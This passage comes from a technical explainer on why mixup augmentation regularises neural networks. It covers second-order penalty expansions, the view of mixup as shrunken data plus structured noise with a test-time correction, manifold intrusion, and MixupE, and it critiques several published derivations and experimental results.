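because λ² + (1−λ)² = 1 − 2λ(1−λ), which averages to 1−m. On centred inputs without an intercept, the average residual is −ȳ, the negative of the mean label, which doesn't depend on w. If the model has an intercept, the inputs need not be centred at all. Ordinary least squares then minimises the average squared residual and also makes the average residual zero, so it minimises both parts at once.

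Carratino and colleagues also prove that mixup has no effect on linear least squares, but the constant in their formula is wrong. They work with the folded weight θ, the larger of λ and 1−λ, with mean θ̄ and variance σ². The sum λ² + (1−λ)² doesn't change when θ replaces λ, so the factor on the standard loss should be

1 − m = E[θ² + (1−θ)²] = 2σ² + θ̄² + (1−θ̄)².

The paper gives the factor as ½[2σ² + 2θ̄² + (1−θ̄)²]. At α = 1, where θ̄ = 3/4 and σ² = 1/48, this equals 0.61, but the correct factor is 2/3. The error comes from a step in the proof that adds the loss on the transformed data to a penalty. That step keeps the ½ of the squared error in the penalty but drops it from the loss, so the loss counts double. The published 2022 version has the same error. It doesn't affect the conclusion, because the minimum is in the same place for any positive factor.

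Keeping only some of the terms would give the wrong line. Adding R1 alone to the standard loss multiplies the least-squares slope by (1−m)/(1−2m), and adding R2 alone multiplies it by 1/(1+m).

| Terms added to the standard loss | Slope at α = 0.2 | Slope at α = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 1 |
| R1 only | 1.2 | 2 |
| R2 only | 0.875 | 0.75 |
| R1 and R2 | 1 | 1 |

(The slopes are multiples of the ordinary least-squares slope.)

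R1 moves the inputs towards the mean but leaves the labels unchanged, so a steeper line fits better. R2 penalises steepness by exactly enough to cancel this effect. They cancel because the original mixup loss blends both inputs and labels, and blending two points on a line gives another point on that line. The single-label form separates the movement of the inputs from that of the labels, so the cancellation appears only when the terms are combined. R2 alone is therefore not evidence that mixup flattens a network, even though R2 is never negative.

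*From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026), a theoretical paper on learning from data that come from several environments, obtains the same structure for a slightly different linear model, in which the prediction is one feature times a product of two weights. Mixup adds no new kind of term to the squared loss and only replaces the averages of x² and xy with their averages over the blended data. On centred data, both averages shrink by the factor 1−m, so the slope doesn't change.

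If the data aren't centred and the model has no intercept, the two averages can change by different factors. For example, fitting a line through the origin to the points (0, 1) and (1, 1) by ordinary least squares gives a slope of 1. With mixup at α = 1, the average of xy stays at 1/2 while the average of x² falls from 1/2 to 5/12, so the slope rises to 1.2.

### A simpler penalty that belongs to a different method

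For generalised linear models, in which f(x) = w·x, Zhang, Deng and colleagues also derive a much simpler formula. With centred data and covariance matrix Σ, their Lemma 3.3 replaces the three terms with a single one:

½ · [(1/n) Σ_i h″(f_i)] · E[(1−λ)²/λ²] · wᵀΣw,

where λ follows the reweighted Beta distribution. This is never negative for convex h, so it would make mixup a pure penalty, much like dropout. But it contradicts the least-squares result, because a positive multiple of wᵀΣw shrinks the slope.

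The discrepancy comes from the first step of the proof, which divides each blended input by its own λ. The input becomes x_i + ((1−λ)/λ)x_j, whose average over partners is x_i when the data are centred, so R1 disappears. The paper's justification is that a linear model's predictions don't depend on the scale of the data. This is true if every input is divided by the same constant, because the weights can make up for it. But λ differs from blend to blend, so no single w can make up for it. As Carratino and colleagues point out in their published version, the formula describes a variant of mixup with rescaled inputs, not mixup itself.

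At α = 2, E[(1−λ)²/λ²] is 3, and in linear least squares the variant cuts the slope to a quarter of its ordinary value, while mixup leaves it unchanged. For α ≤ 1, the expectation is infinite because λ is too often close to zero. This range includes the values 0.2, 0.4 and 1 used in the original mixup experiments. The paper's generalisation bound for these models starts from the simplified formula, so it has the same problem.

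### Other ways of choosing partners

The derivation assumes little about how mixup picks the partner x_j. If another scheme draws x_j from a distribution that depends on x_i, the same steps give the same three terms, but with different averages of d and ddᵀ.

*k-Mixup Regularization for Deep Learning via Optimal Transport* (Greenewald, Gu and colleagues, 2021) derives a version of the lemma for a scheme that tends to pair nearby points. The scheme draws two random batches of k examples, pairs them to minimize the total squared distance within pairs, and blends each pair as usual. Ordinary mixup is the case k = 1. In the lemma, a local distribution D_i replaces the uniform distribution over the training set and gives more weight to the points that x_i is often paired with. R1 then involves the direction to a local mean instead of the global mean, and R2 and R3 involve a local spread matrix.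 The pairs don't depend on which batch comes first, so each pair is equally likely in either order and the single-label form still holds.

The local spread can be much smaller when the data form clusters. With two equally large, well-separated clusters, half of the pairs in ordinary mixup join points from different clusters. With k = 32, only about 10% do, because the best pairing crosses between clusters only when the two batches contain different numbers of points from each. Within a cluster, distances shrink more slowly as k grows. Greenewald and colleagues show that the average squared distance between paired points falls at least as fast as k^(−2/D), up to a constant, for data on a surface of dimension D. If D is 20, k must be about 1,000 times larger to halve this bound. In their experiments, k > 1 often improved on ordinary mixup and otherwise did about as well. On their toy data sets,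 the advantage was greatest at large α, where ordinary mixup places many blends far from the data.

Blending more than two examples also changes the spread. Park and colleagues extend the lemma to blends of n examples, with weights drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, which generalizes the Beta to more than two weights. Each input then moves towards a weighted average of several partners, which varies less than a single partner does. As a result, part of the weight in R2 and R3 moves from the full matrix S_i to (x̄ − x_i)(x̄ − x_i)ᵀ, the part of S_i that comes only from the distance to the mean. With n = 2, the formulas reduce to those of Lemma 3.1.

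### Masks and CutMix

The main result of Park and colleagues covers schemes that mix some pixels more than others. Pixel k has its own weight M_k in the mask and moves by (1−M_k)(x_jk − x_ik) instead of by t times the difference. The expansion is now in all the values 1−M_k at once, but the chain rule works as before. If the mask averages λ at every pixel, R1 is the same for every scheme. In R2 and R3, the product of the derivatives at pixels k and l gets the coefficient

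a_kl = E[(1−M_k)(1−M_l)],

which multiplies the corresponding entry of the spread matrix.

In mixup, M_k = λ everywhere, so every pair of pixels has the same coefficient, (1−λ)². In CutMix, a_kl is the probability that the pasted box covers both pixels, which is large for neighbouring pixels and small for distant ones. At λ = 0.5, the mixup coefficient is 0.25 for every pair. The CutMix coefficient averages 0.5 for a pixel paired with itself and is 0 for pixels in opposite corners, because the sides of the box are only 71% as long as those of the image.

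The coefficient a_kl equals (1−λ)² plus the covariance between the mask's values at the two pixels. Mixup's mask is constant, so its covariance is zero. If h is convex, any other mask with the same average adds a non-negative amount to R2, so for a given λ mixup has the smallest gradient penalty of all these schemes. Conversely, Park and colleagues show that adding any valid covariance matrix to mixup's coefficients gives the coefficients of some mask, although that mask may need values below 0 or above 1.

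CutMix doesn't quite satisfy the theorem's assumptions. A box that must fit inside the image covers central pixels more often than corner pixels, so the mask's average isn't λ at every pixel. The two halves of CutMix's single-label form also don't combine into one. The contrast between near and distant pixels still holds despite this second problem, because a mask and its complement have the same covariance.

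Park and colleagues looked for this contrast in networks trained on ImageNet images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. They multiplied the output's derivatives at pairs of pixels and compared the products at different distances. In the network trained with CutMix, the products were small for nearby pixels, where CutMix's coefficients are large. They then tested the prediction that CutMix would do better than mixup when nearby pixels matter more, and worse when they matter less, using a 100-class subset of ImageNet. When training crops covered most of the photograph, so that objects appeared small and nearby pixels should matter more, CutMix reached 64.4% accuracy and mixup 58.3%. With tight crops that made objects large, mixup reached 67.7% and CutMix 67.0%. The order changed as predicted, but a lead of 0.7 points is small, and crop size changes much more about the task than which pixel distances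 matter.

They also built two hybrids with coefficients between those of mixup and CutMix. One, HMix, pastes a smaller box and blends the rest of the image. On the full ImageNet, ResNet-50 reached 78.38% accuracy with HMix, 78.04% with CutMix, 77.78% with mixup and 75.68% without mixing.

Later work on mixing schemes still uses second-order expansions of this kind. *S²-FracMix* (2026) keeps each image's label and adds fractal patterns to the image's most informative regions. Its expansion gives the loss on the transformed image plus a curvature penalty, weighted by a covariance matrix that depends on the mask. The penalty grows with the square of the mixing strength, so the paper predicts that accuracy will rise and then fall as the strength increases. Accuracy did peak at a strength of 0.2 and was lower at 0.5. This is only weak evidence for the formula, because almost any regulariser works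 best at some intermediate strength.

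## Second view: shrunken data plus structured noise

The first view expands the loss around the original training points, but mixup's blends can lie far from those points and are, on average, shifted toward the mean of the data. For each example, Carratino and colleagues instead expand around the average position of the blends in which that example has the larger share. Like the first view, theirs starts from an exact identity, but it keeps the labels blended.

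### Folding the mixing weight

Blending x_i with x_j at λ = 0.3 gives the same image and label as blending x_j with x_i at λ = 0.7. The larger of the two shares, θ = max(λ, 1−λ), is the folded weight. The mixup loss contains each pair in both orders, and under Beta(α, α) λ and 1−λ have the same distribution. Swapping the two examples whenever λ is below 1/2 therefore leaves the average unchanged:

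L_mix = (1/n²) Σ_i Σ_j E_θ[ ℓ( f(θx_i + (1−θ)x_j), θy_i + (1−θ)y_j ) ].

Here θ follows Beta(α, α) cut off to the interval from 1/2 to 1, so x_i always has at least half of the blend.

This step works for any loss, including absolute error, where the single-label form fails. The conjugacy step that Zhang, Deng and colleagues use accepts any Beta(α, β) but needs a loss that is linear in the label. The folding proof needs a symmetric mixing distribution, but this restriction is mild because every asymmetric mixing distribution gives the same loss as some symmetric one.

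### Theorem 1

Fix example i and average its blends over θ and over the partner j. The partner averages to the data mean x̄ and θ averages to θ̄, so the average blended input and label are

x_i* = x̄ + θ̄(x_i − x̄),

y_i* = ȳ + θ̄(y_i − ȳ).

Both lie a fraction θ̄ of the way from the mean to the original. Now let δ_i and ε_i be whatever is left over in a particular blend:

δ_i = (θ − θ̄)(x_i − x̄) + (1 − θ)(x_j − x̄),

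ε_i = (θ − θ̄)(y_i − ȳ) + (1 − θ)(y_j − ȳ).

Adding δ_i to x_i* gives back θx_i + (1−θ)x_j, and the same goes for the labels. Both leftovers average to zero, because x_i* and y_i* are the averages. Substituting them into the folded loss gives Theorem 1 of Carratino and colleagues:

L_mix = (1/n) Σ_i E[ ℓ( f(x_i* + δ_i), y_i* + ε_i ) ].

So mixup is exactly equivalent to ordinary training on data shrunk towards their mean, with zero-mean noise added to both inputs and labels. This holds even if f is not smooth.

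At α = 1, θ is uniform between 1/2 and 1, with mean θ̄ = 3/4 and variance σ² = (1/2)²/12 = 1/48. So every training image and its label move a quarter of the way to the average image and the average label. For other values of α, Carratino and colleagues compute θ̄ as the probability that a Beta(α+1, α) variable exceeds 1/2. In the single-label form, this is also the probability that the example keeping its label has the larger share. θ̄ is about 0.90 at α = 0.2 and 0.82 at α = 0.5.

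### Label smoothing inside mixup

Label smoothing, an older technique, moves a fraction of each label's probability from the true class to a fixed distribution over classes. The shrunken label y_i* has this form, with fraction 1−θ̄ and the class frequencies ȳ as the fixed distribution. At α = 1 with ten balanced classes, the fraction is 0.25, so the true class gets 0.75 + 0.25/10 = 0.775 and each of the others gets 0.025.

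This is a lot of smoothing by ordinary standards. *On Mixup Training* (2019) found that plain label smoothing worked best on image data sets when it moved 0.05 to 0.1 of the probability to the wrong classes. With ten classes, mixup moves 0.225 at α = 1 and about 0.09 at α = 0.2.

Carratino and colleagues prove that smoothing makes a linear model with cross-entropy less certain on average. Among all sets of predictions q_i that satisfy Σ_i (q_i − y_i*)x_iᵀ = 0, those of the model trained on smoothed labels have the highest average entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. Let p_i be the predictions of the model trained on the original labels. The blends θ̄p_i + (1−θ̄)ȳ satisfy the same condition, so the smoothed model's average entropy is at least as high as that of the blends. Because entropy is concave, the blends' average entropy is at least θ̄ times the average entropy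 of the p_i plus (1−θ̄) times the entropy of ȳ. At α = 1 with ten balanced classes, the smoothed model's average entropy is therefore at least 0.25 × ln 10 ≈ 0.58, out of a maximum of ln 10 ≈ 2.30, even if the original model was completely certain. With LeNet on CIFAR-10, label smoothing made predictions less confident than ordinary training did, and mixup made them less confident still.

The figure of 0.25 depends on the decision to fold, though. Any random blend equals its average plus zero-mean noise, and the average depends on which example the algebra treats as the main one. At α = 1, the same mixup loss has at least three exact descriptions:

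| Description | Inputs keep this fraction of their distance from the mean | Labels keep | Input noise left over, as a share of the data's variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unfolded λ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 42% |
| Single-label form | 2/3 | all | 22% |
| Folded θ | 3/4 | 3/4 | 10% |

The single-label form has no label smoothing. Its uncertainty comes from blends in which the label belongs to the smaller ingredient. Mixup therefore doesn't contain a definite, measurable amount of label smoothing. Folding leaves the least noise of the three forms, which is useful if the next step is a Taylor expansion.

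### The structure of the noise

The first part of δ_i is a jitter along the line between x_i and the mean, and the second is a random step in the direction of the partner. The two are uncorrelated, since the partner's deviation from the mean averages to zero. Write Σ_xx for the covariance matrix of the inputs and Σ_xy for their covariance with the labels, and set γ² = E[(1−θ)²] = σ² + (1−θ̄)². The input noise then has covariance

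D_i = σ²(x_i − x̄)(x_i − x̄)ᵀ + γ²Σ_xx,

and its covariance with the label noise is

c_i = σ²(y_i − ȳ)(x_i − x̄) + γ²Σ_xy.

The label noise has the same form, with labels in place of inputs. At α = 1, γ² is 1/48 + 1/16 = 1/12.

The Gaussian input noise Bishop analysed has the same variance in every direction and does not change the label. Mixup noise follows the directions in which the data vary, is larger for examples far from the mean, and changes the label along with the input, because the same θ and the same partner produce both changes. If a program blended the labels with an independently drawn weight and partner, c_i would be zero.

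### Theorem 2

The second step is a Taylor expansion around (x_i*, y_i*), to second order in δ_i and ε_i jointly. The first-order terms vanish on average because δ_i and ε_i have mean zero. In the first view, the average step from x_i was not zero, so the term R1 survived. Here (x_i*, y_i*) already includes the average step, so its effect appears in the loss on the shrunken data.

For a label-linear loss with one output, the second-order terms give

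L_mix ≈ (1/n) Σ_i [ ℓ(f, y_i*) + ½h″(f)∇fᵀD_i∇f + ½(h′(f) − y_i*) tr(D_i∇²f) − c_i·∇f ],

where f and its derivatives are values at x_i*. The second and third terms are the familiar gradient and curvature parts. The last one is new, and it comes from the −y·f part of the loss: when the input noise raises f and the label noise raises y at the same time, the loss falls. It therefore rewards a slope that points the way the labels vary with the inputs.

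Carratino and colleagues combine this reward with the gradient part by completing the square. With J_i = D_i⁻¹c_i / h″(f), the two terms together equal

½h″(f)(∇f − J_i)ᵀD_i(∇f − J_i) − ½ c_iᵀD_i⁻¹c_i / h″(f).

Theorem 2 generalizes this result to any twice-differentiable loss and any number of outputs. It has four terms: the squared distance from J_i, the curvature term, the subtracted remainder, and a term for the label noise alone. The last is zero for cross-entropy and constant for squared error. The paper calls the terms R1 to R4, but they are different from R1 to R3 in the first view. If a pixel never varies, D_i has no inverse. With several classes, the matrix that replaces h″ never has one, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A pseudo-inverse handles both cases, and the version before completing the square needs no inverse.

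In the example from the first view, the training points were x = −1 with label 0 and x = 1 with label 1, with f(x) = 2x, cross-entropy and α = 1. The shrunken points are ±0.75, with labels 0.125 and 0.875, and the loss on them is 0.389. The gradient part adds 0.031, the reward subtracts 0.104, and the curvature is zero, for a total of 0.316. This is much closer to the exact mixup loss of 0.320 than the 0.276 from expanding around the original points.

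Training LeNet on this approximation without its curvature term also gave results close to mixup's. The approximation becomes exact as α goes to 0, where mixup fades out, but not as α goes to infinity. As α grows, θ approaches 1/2 and σ² approaches 0, but γ² approaches 1/4 because every blend still contains half of a random partner. Carratino and colleagues give the opposite limit in the 2022 version, where they remark that the approximation converges to the true mixup loss as α goes to infinity and describe this as the amount of mixup shrinking.

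### A target slope that isn't zero

With squared error, h″ is 1 and J_i = D_i⁻¹c_i. J_i is then the slope of a least-squares linear fit of the labels to the inputs that passes through the point of means and gives example i extra weight. At α = 1, the extra weight is a fifth of the total. The penalty is smallest when the network's input gradient at x_i* equals this slope, whereas noise and dropout penalties are smallest when the gradient is zero.

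This also explains why mixup doesn't change linear least squares, because the target is the line the model would find anyway. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues, 2026) confirms this and shows that label smoothing alone does shrink the least-squares solution, by the same factor as the labels.

For cross-entropy, J_i includes a division by h″ = p(1−p), which converts a slope in probability into a slope in the logit. The predicted probability has slope h″∇f, so when ∇f = J_i, the probability changes at the rate of the linear fit. In the two-point example, the linear fit has slope 0.5 but the model's probability has slope 0.149 × 2 = 0.30 at the shrunken points, so the penalty favours a steeper model.

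The minimum of the exact mixup loss shows the same effect. Ordinary training would steepen this line without limit, because the two points are separable. Training on the shrunken data without the noise would stop at a slope of 2.6, where the predictions match the smoothed labels. The exact mixup loss reaches its minimum at a slope of about 3.5. Mixup's smoothed labels therefore limit the slope here, while its noise increases it.

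Carratino and colleagues suggest that the gradient penalty disappears when predictions become very confident, as it does for dropout, and that label smoothing prevents this by keeping p away from 0 and 1. This is true of the part that grows with the square of the slope, whose weight is p(1−p), but not of the completed square as a whole. As p approaches 0 or 1, J_i grows without bound, and so does the squared distance, but the subtracted remainder cancels this growth. In the limit, only the reward −c_i·∇f remains, and it doesn't depend on confidence.

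Carratino and colleagues suggest that the interaction between label smoothing and the gradient penalty may explain why blending only the inputs works less well than mixup. Blending inputs and labels independently also works less well, and they suggest that the loss of the linear target may explain this. This fits the formula, since c_i and the target slope are both zero without linked labels. It remains a suggestion, because no experiment in the paper changes the target while holding everything else fixed.

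### The correction at test time

If mixup trains a network to map shrunken inputs to shrunken labels, then giving it an ordinary test image is a mismatch. Carratino and colleagues propose shrinking the test input in the same way and then undoing the shrinkage of the output:

pred(x) = ȳ(1 − 1/θ̄) + (1/θ̄) f(x̄ + θ̄(x − x̄)).

This is the inverse of y* = ȳ + θ̄(y − ȳ), applied to the network's output. It takes one extra line of code and no retraining.

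In classification with balanced classes, the first term adds the same constant to every logit and has no effect on the probabilities. This leaves a network applied to a shrunken image, with its logits divided by θ̄. Dividing logits by a constant is called temperature scaling, a standard way to improve calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Practitioners normally tune the temperature on held-out data, but here α fixes it in advance. Because θ̄ is below 1, the division always makes the predictions more confident. At α = 0.5, it multiplies the logits by 1.22.

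The derivation is exact for regression but only a heuristic for classification, because mixup shrinks label probabilities, while the formula rescales logits. Suppose a network trained at α = 1 reproduces the smoothed labels of the ten-class example exactly, giving the true class a probability of 0.775. Dividing its logits by 0.75 raises that probability to 0.915, but undoing the smoothing would raise it to 1. For a ReLU network without bias terms, on centred inputs with balanced classes, the correction has no effect, because shrinking the input and dividing the output cancel. Any benefit in practice therefore depends on bias terms and normalisation layers.

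In 2020, Carratino and colleagues tested the correction on ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with mixup. Expected calibration error groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better. The results are means over ten runs.

| Test images | α | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, corrected | Calibration error, uncorrected | Calibration error, corrected |
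| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard ImageNet | 0.25 | 77.54% | 77.64% | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| Standard ImageNet | 0.5 | 77.66% | 77.80% | 0.071 | 0.028 |
| Newly collected (ImageNetV2) | 0.25 | 65.43% | 65.60% | 0.034 | 0.075 |
| Newly collected (ImageNetV2) | 0.5 | 65.75% | 65.93% | 0.042 | 0.072 |
| Corrupted (ImageNet-C) | 0.25 | 46.62% | 46.38% | 0.065 | 0.104 |
| Corrupted (ImageNet-C) | 0.5 | 47.61% | 47.19% | 0.079 | 0.110 |

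The clearest gain is in calibration on the standard test set at α = 0.5. Accuracy gains on that set are about as large as the standard errors, which are 0.06 to 0.09 points at α = 0.5 and about 0.2 at α = 0.25. At α = 0.25, calibration got slightly worse, although cross-entropy on the test set improved from 0.896 to 0.882.

On images corrupted by noise and other distortions, the correction lowered accuracy and increased the calibration error at both values of α. On the new photographs of ImageNetV2, accuracy rose slightly but calibration got worse. Networks probably lose accuracy on unfamiliar images faster than they lose confidence, so extra confidence widens the gap. On corrupted versions of the CIFAR sets, the disadvantage grew as the corruption became more severe.

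With ResNet-34 on the ordinary CIFAR test sets, the correction improved accuracy, loss and calibration overall, and the gains were larger at larger α. It always made networks trained without mixup worse. Carratino and colleagues take this as evidence that the correction is specific to mixup. The result does show that shrinking and sharpening don't help networks in general. But a network trained without mixup has never seen shrunken images and is often already overconfident, so we would expect the correction to hurt it even if Theorem 1 had little to do with the gains.

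### Separating the shrinkage from the noise

Later work supports the premise that mixup's blended labels make networks too cautious. *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* (2020) traced the poor calibration of mixup ensembles to this caution, which averaging several networks increased. But the size of the effect varies. *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (2023) tuned a temperature for mixup-trained networks on the two CIFAR datasets and on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, and found that this made very little difference. A fixed temperature computed from α therefore can't be right in both situations.

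Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Pitfall of Mixup for Uncertainty Calibration*, used Theorem 1 to ask which part of mixup affects calibration. One variant kept the shrunken inputs and labels but dropped the noise. Another blended labels but not inputs. Two more blended inputs but kept the original labels, one pairing any two examples and the other only examples of the same class. The researchers trained ResNets on four image data sets and measured calibration after tuning a temperature for each network. The two variants with softened labels had much larger calibration errors than the two with original labels. They also made less confident predictions during training.

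However, the variants with original labels were always less accurate than full mixup and not consistently more accurate than ordinary training. Softened labels thus seem to harm calibration in a way that a single temperature can't repair, which is a reason not to rely on θ̄ as the remedy. Since the variant without noise was among the badly calibrated ones, shrinking the labels is enough to cause the problem. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the noise in Theorem 1, because none of the four variants applies the correlated noise to unshrunken data.

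## Third view: a constraint along whole segments that no short list of penalties captures

The first two views replace the mixup loss with quantities measured at n points, either the original examples or the shrunken ones, but the mixup loss evaluates the network all along the segments between pairs of examples. *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization* (Guo, Mao and Zhang, 2018) starts from these segments, and it appeared two years before either expansion.

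### Linearity where there are no data

Guo and colleagues define the data manifold as the set of all valid inputs, such as every image that really shows a digit. Each valid input has exactly one label. Most possible images lie off the manifold and have no label, so a classifier can do anything there without being wrong. Rotating a training image adds a constraint on the manifold. Mixup adds one off it, by demanding that for pairs of examples from different classes

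G(λx_i + (1−λ)x_j) = λG(x_i) + (1−λ)G(x_j),

where G(x) is the list of class probabilities. This has to hold for every λ in some range, and the network's slope and curvature at one end of a segment don't determine whether it does.

The condition applies to probabilities, and with cross-entropy the logits that satisfy it have no Taylor expansion at the original examples, which is where the first view expands. Suppose a segment runs from an example of class 1 to an example of class 0, and no other segment crosses it. At a fraction t of the way along it, predicting class 1 with probability 1−t minimises the mixup loss, so the best logit is log((1−t)/t). As t goes to 0, this logit and its slope both grow without limit. A real network has finite logits and can only approximate this shape.

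The straight-line target is questionable for simple models. A linear model's logit changes at a constant rate along a segment, so its predicted probability follows an S-shaped curve. In *GenLabel*, Sohn, Shang and colleagues (2022) gave the blends labels that follow such a curve and trained logistic regression on 160 small tabular data sets. Accuracy rose on 87 of them, fell on 50 and stayed the same on 23.

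### Manifold intrusion

The linearity condition can also contradict the data. Guo and colleagues show handwritten digits in which a half-and-half blend of a "1" and a "5" looks like an "8". Mixup labels this image half "1" and half "5", although real images very close to it have the label "8". They call this manifold intrusion. They prove in their Lemma 1 that if blends of two classes land on the manifold for a range of λ with positive probability, no function can satisfy both the linearity condition and the true labels, because the same point would need two different labels. A conflict can also occur without a third class, since a blend that lands on a real "1" still gets a mixed label.

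Chidambaram, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training*, derive the best possible classifier for these cases. Under cross-entropy, its prediction near a point x is the average label of the blends near x. Their smallest example has three points on a line, at 0, 1 and 2, with classes 1, 2 and 1. When α is very large, every blend is a midpoint. Two of the nine ordered pairs, (0, 2) and (2, 0), then put a class-1 label on the point at 1, and only (1, 1) gives it class 2. The average label there is two-thirds class 1, so the best continuous classifier misclassifies the training example at 1.

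Chidambaram and colleagues trained a two-layer network on the three points. The network should have given the middle point a class 1 probability of 0, but it gave 0.156 at α = 1, 0.603 at α = 32 and 0.650 at α = 128. The last figure is close to the limit of 2/3.

The penalties R1, R2 and R3 do not capture this conflict. Each has one term per training example, which combines the output, slope or curvature at x_i with the label of x_i. The other examples enter only through their inputs, in x̄ and S_i. On the three-point line, the conflict is between the output at the middle point and the labels of the outer two, and no term contains both. If the network is flat around each training point, all three penalties are zero, however sharply the network changes between the points.

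In the second view, the labels of the other examples enter only through the mean ȳ and the covariance Σ_xy, neither of which depends on what lies between two particular examples. For very large α, the middle point of the three stays where it is and its label becomes one-third class 1, but the blends that land there are two-thirds class 1, so the noise terms would have to account for the difference.

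### How often blends collide with real examples

Guo and colleagues attributed the cases where mixup increased error to intrusion. With the default setting, mixup raised the error from 0.52% to 0.57% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, from 7.68% to 7.88% on a fifth of CIFAR-10, and from 28.47% to 29.39% on a fifth of CIFAR-100. It reduced error on the other four data sets, including the full CIFAR sets.

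The proposed remedy, AdaMixUp, trains one network to choose a range of mixing weights for each pair and another to tell blends from real examples. It had lower error than mixup on all seven data sets, including 3.52% against 4.24% on CIFAR-10. The learned range on CIFAR-10 averaged about 0.48 to 0.51. Blends with these weights lie about midway between the two original examples, where a second-order expansion around either one is least reliable.

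Chidambaram and colleagues dispute the explanation for images. A blend close to a real example does harm only if the network can't change its output fast enough to fit both, and deep networks can change their output very fast. They measured the distance from blends to real images of other classes on MNIST and both CIFAR sets, at α = 1024, where nearly every blend is a midpoint. The smallest distances were 11.4, 17.7 and 12.9, far too large to force a conflict. Training accuracy on the original images also stayed within one percentage point of ordinary training, even though the network saw almost no unmixed images.

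*Embedding Space Interpolation Beyond Mini-Batch, Beyond Pairs and Beyond Examples* (2023) supports the same conclusion. It measured how far blends lie from other classes in the internal representation of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, and found almost the same distance, 0.45 to 0.47, for five mixing methods. It suggests this is because real data fill only a tiny part of the space, so blends mostly land in empty regions.

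In low-dimensional data, blends are more likely to land near real examples of another class. Sohn and colleagues counted a blend as intruding if its nearest real example had a different label from both of the examples mixed to make it. Removing such blends raised accuracy by more than one point on 24 of 38 tabular data sets with at most 20 features, and changed it by less than a point on the other 14. On a toy data set with two classes, each made up of two circles, mixup was about 34 points less accurate than ordinary training.

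Text may fall somewhere in between. *inversedMixup* (2026) turned blended sentence representations back into sentences and asked ChatGPT whether the mixed label still fitted, for 100 sentences from the TREC data set. Intrusion, where the mixed label no longer fits, became rarer as one original sentence's share of the blend grew.

An obvious precaution is to blend only examples that are close together, as *Preventing Manifold Intrusion with Locality* (2022) proposes. This also shortens the steps, which makes the Taylor expansion more accurate.

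### Expanding to every order

A different objection accepts the expansion but not the decision to stop at the second order. Zou, Verma and colleagues (2022), in *MixupE*, start from the single-label form and expand to an arbitrary order K. As before, let d = x_j − x_i and g(t) = f(x_i + td). The k-th derivative g⁽ᵏ⁾(0) is a directional derivative, which describes how f changes at x_i along the line towards x_j. Write the total change in the output as tΔ, where

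Δ = Σ_{k=1..K} t^(k−1) g⁽ᵏ⁾(0)/k! + t^(K−1)φ₁(t).

Then expand h around f_i in powers of tΔ. Theorem 1, written here for one output, is

L_mix = L_std + (1/n) Σ_i E[ Σ_{k=1..K} t^k h⁽ᵏ⁾(f_i)Δ^k/k! − t·y_iΔ + t^K φ₂(t) ].

The remainders φ₁ and φ₂ go to 0 as t goes to 0. Collecting the terms in t and t² gives back R1, R2 and R3. The next term, with all derivatives of g taken at 0, is

t³[ h‴(f_i)g′³/6 + h″(f_i)g′g″/2 + (h′(f_i) − y_i)g‴/6 ].

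Higher-order terms in the expansion have more parts. Zou and colleagues conclude that the remainder is small only if the expansion runs to a large, perhaps infinite, order K, and that computing so many derivatives for every pair is impractical. Mixup includes all the orders in one pass through the network, so they recommend adding to mixup instead of replacing it with explicit penalties.

The conclusion is sound, but the argument overstates the expansion's accuracy, because a larger K doesn't always shrink the remainder. The theorem also needs a network that is K times differentiable, which ReLU networks are not. With two-class cross-entropy, the remainder can fail to shrink even when f is linear. The Taylor series of log(1 + e^f) around f_i converges only for outputs within √(f_i² + π²) of f_i. Suppose one example has logit 4 and its partner has logit −4. The series then diverges once t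 exceeds 0.64, which happens for 13% of the steps at α = 1. At the partner itself, the true value of h is 0.018, but the expansion gives −3.27 at second order, 0.88 at fourth order and 7.80 at sixth. For such pairs, even an infinite list of penalties at the training points would not add up to the mixup loss.

### The sign of the first-order term

Zou and colleagues also looked at what the first-order term does during training. For class k it is proportional to

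(p_k − y_k) · ∇f_k(x_i)·(x̄ − x_i).

Zou and colleagues split this term into the length of the gradient, the distance to the mean and a coefficient. The coefficient is the prediction error times the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the direction to the mean. Lowering the loss means shrinking the gradient when the coefficient is positive and enlarging it when the coefficient is negative. For two ResNets on CIFAR-10, the smallest coefficient over all examples and classes was negative early in training. Zou and colleagues call the resulting growth of the gradients unintended.

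In the first view's simplest two-class case, each example contributes (y_i − p_i)f_i to this term, and the contribution is negative if the example is on the wrong side of the decision boundary. Many examples are on the wrong side early in training, so the finding is unsurprising. It also gives little evidence of how common the effect is, since a single example can make the minimum negative.

It is not clear that the effect is a defect, either, since in linear least squares the steepening is what cancels R2.

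### MixupE

MixupE, short for "Mixup Enhanced", adds the first-order term to the mixup loss once more, but with an absolute value around each example's contribution so that it can't go negative. To avoid computing gradients with respect to the input, it uses the approximation above, which needs only outputs:

(m/n) Σ_i |(y_i − p_i)·f_i|.

A factor η sets the strength of this term, and the method then rescales the total to the size of the mixup loss. The only extra computation is a forward pass on the unmixed images, which made ImageNet training 1.3 times slower. The table gives the ImageNet accuracies from 2022, averaged over three runs.

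| Network | No mixing | Mixup | MixupE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 77.2% | 77.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.1% | 79.7% | 80.4% |
| CoAtNet-0 | 79.8% | 80.8% | 81.6% |

The often-quoted gain of 0.8 points over mixup is for CoAtNet-0. The standard deviations for the two mixing methods are 0.1 to 0.3 points.

These gains are weak evidence for the theory behind the method. Zou and colleagues justify the added term by saying that t is small and the first-order term dominates, which is hard to reconcile with their argument for a large K. The penalty also does more than flatten the network. Like R1, it shrinks again as correct predictions become very confident, so it pushes those predictions to become even more confident.

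The strength of the penalty, η, had little effect on error. On CIFAR-100 with PreAct ResNet-50, error was 20.23%, 20.84%, 21.01% and 20.87% as η rose from 0.0001 to 0.1 in factors of ten, compared with 23.03% for mixup. Because the results were so similar across a thousandfold range of strengths, some of the gain may have another cause.

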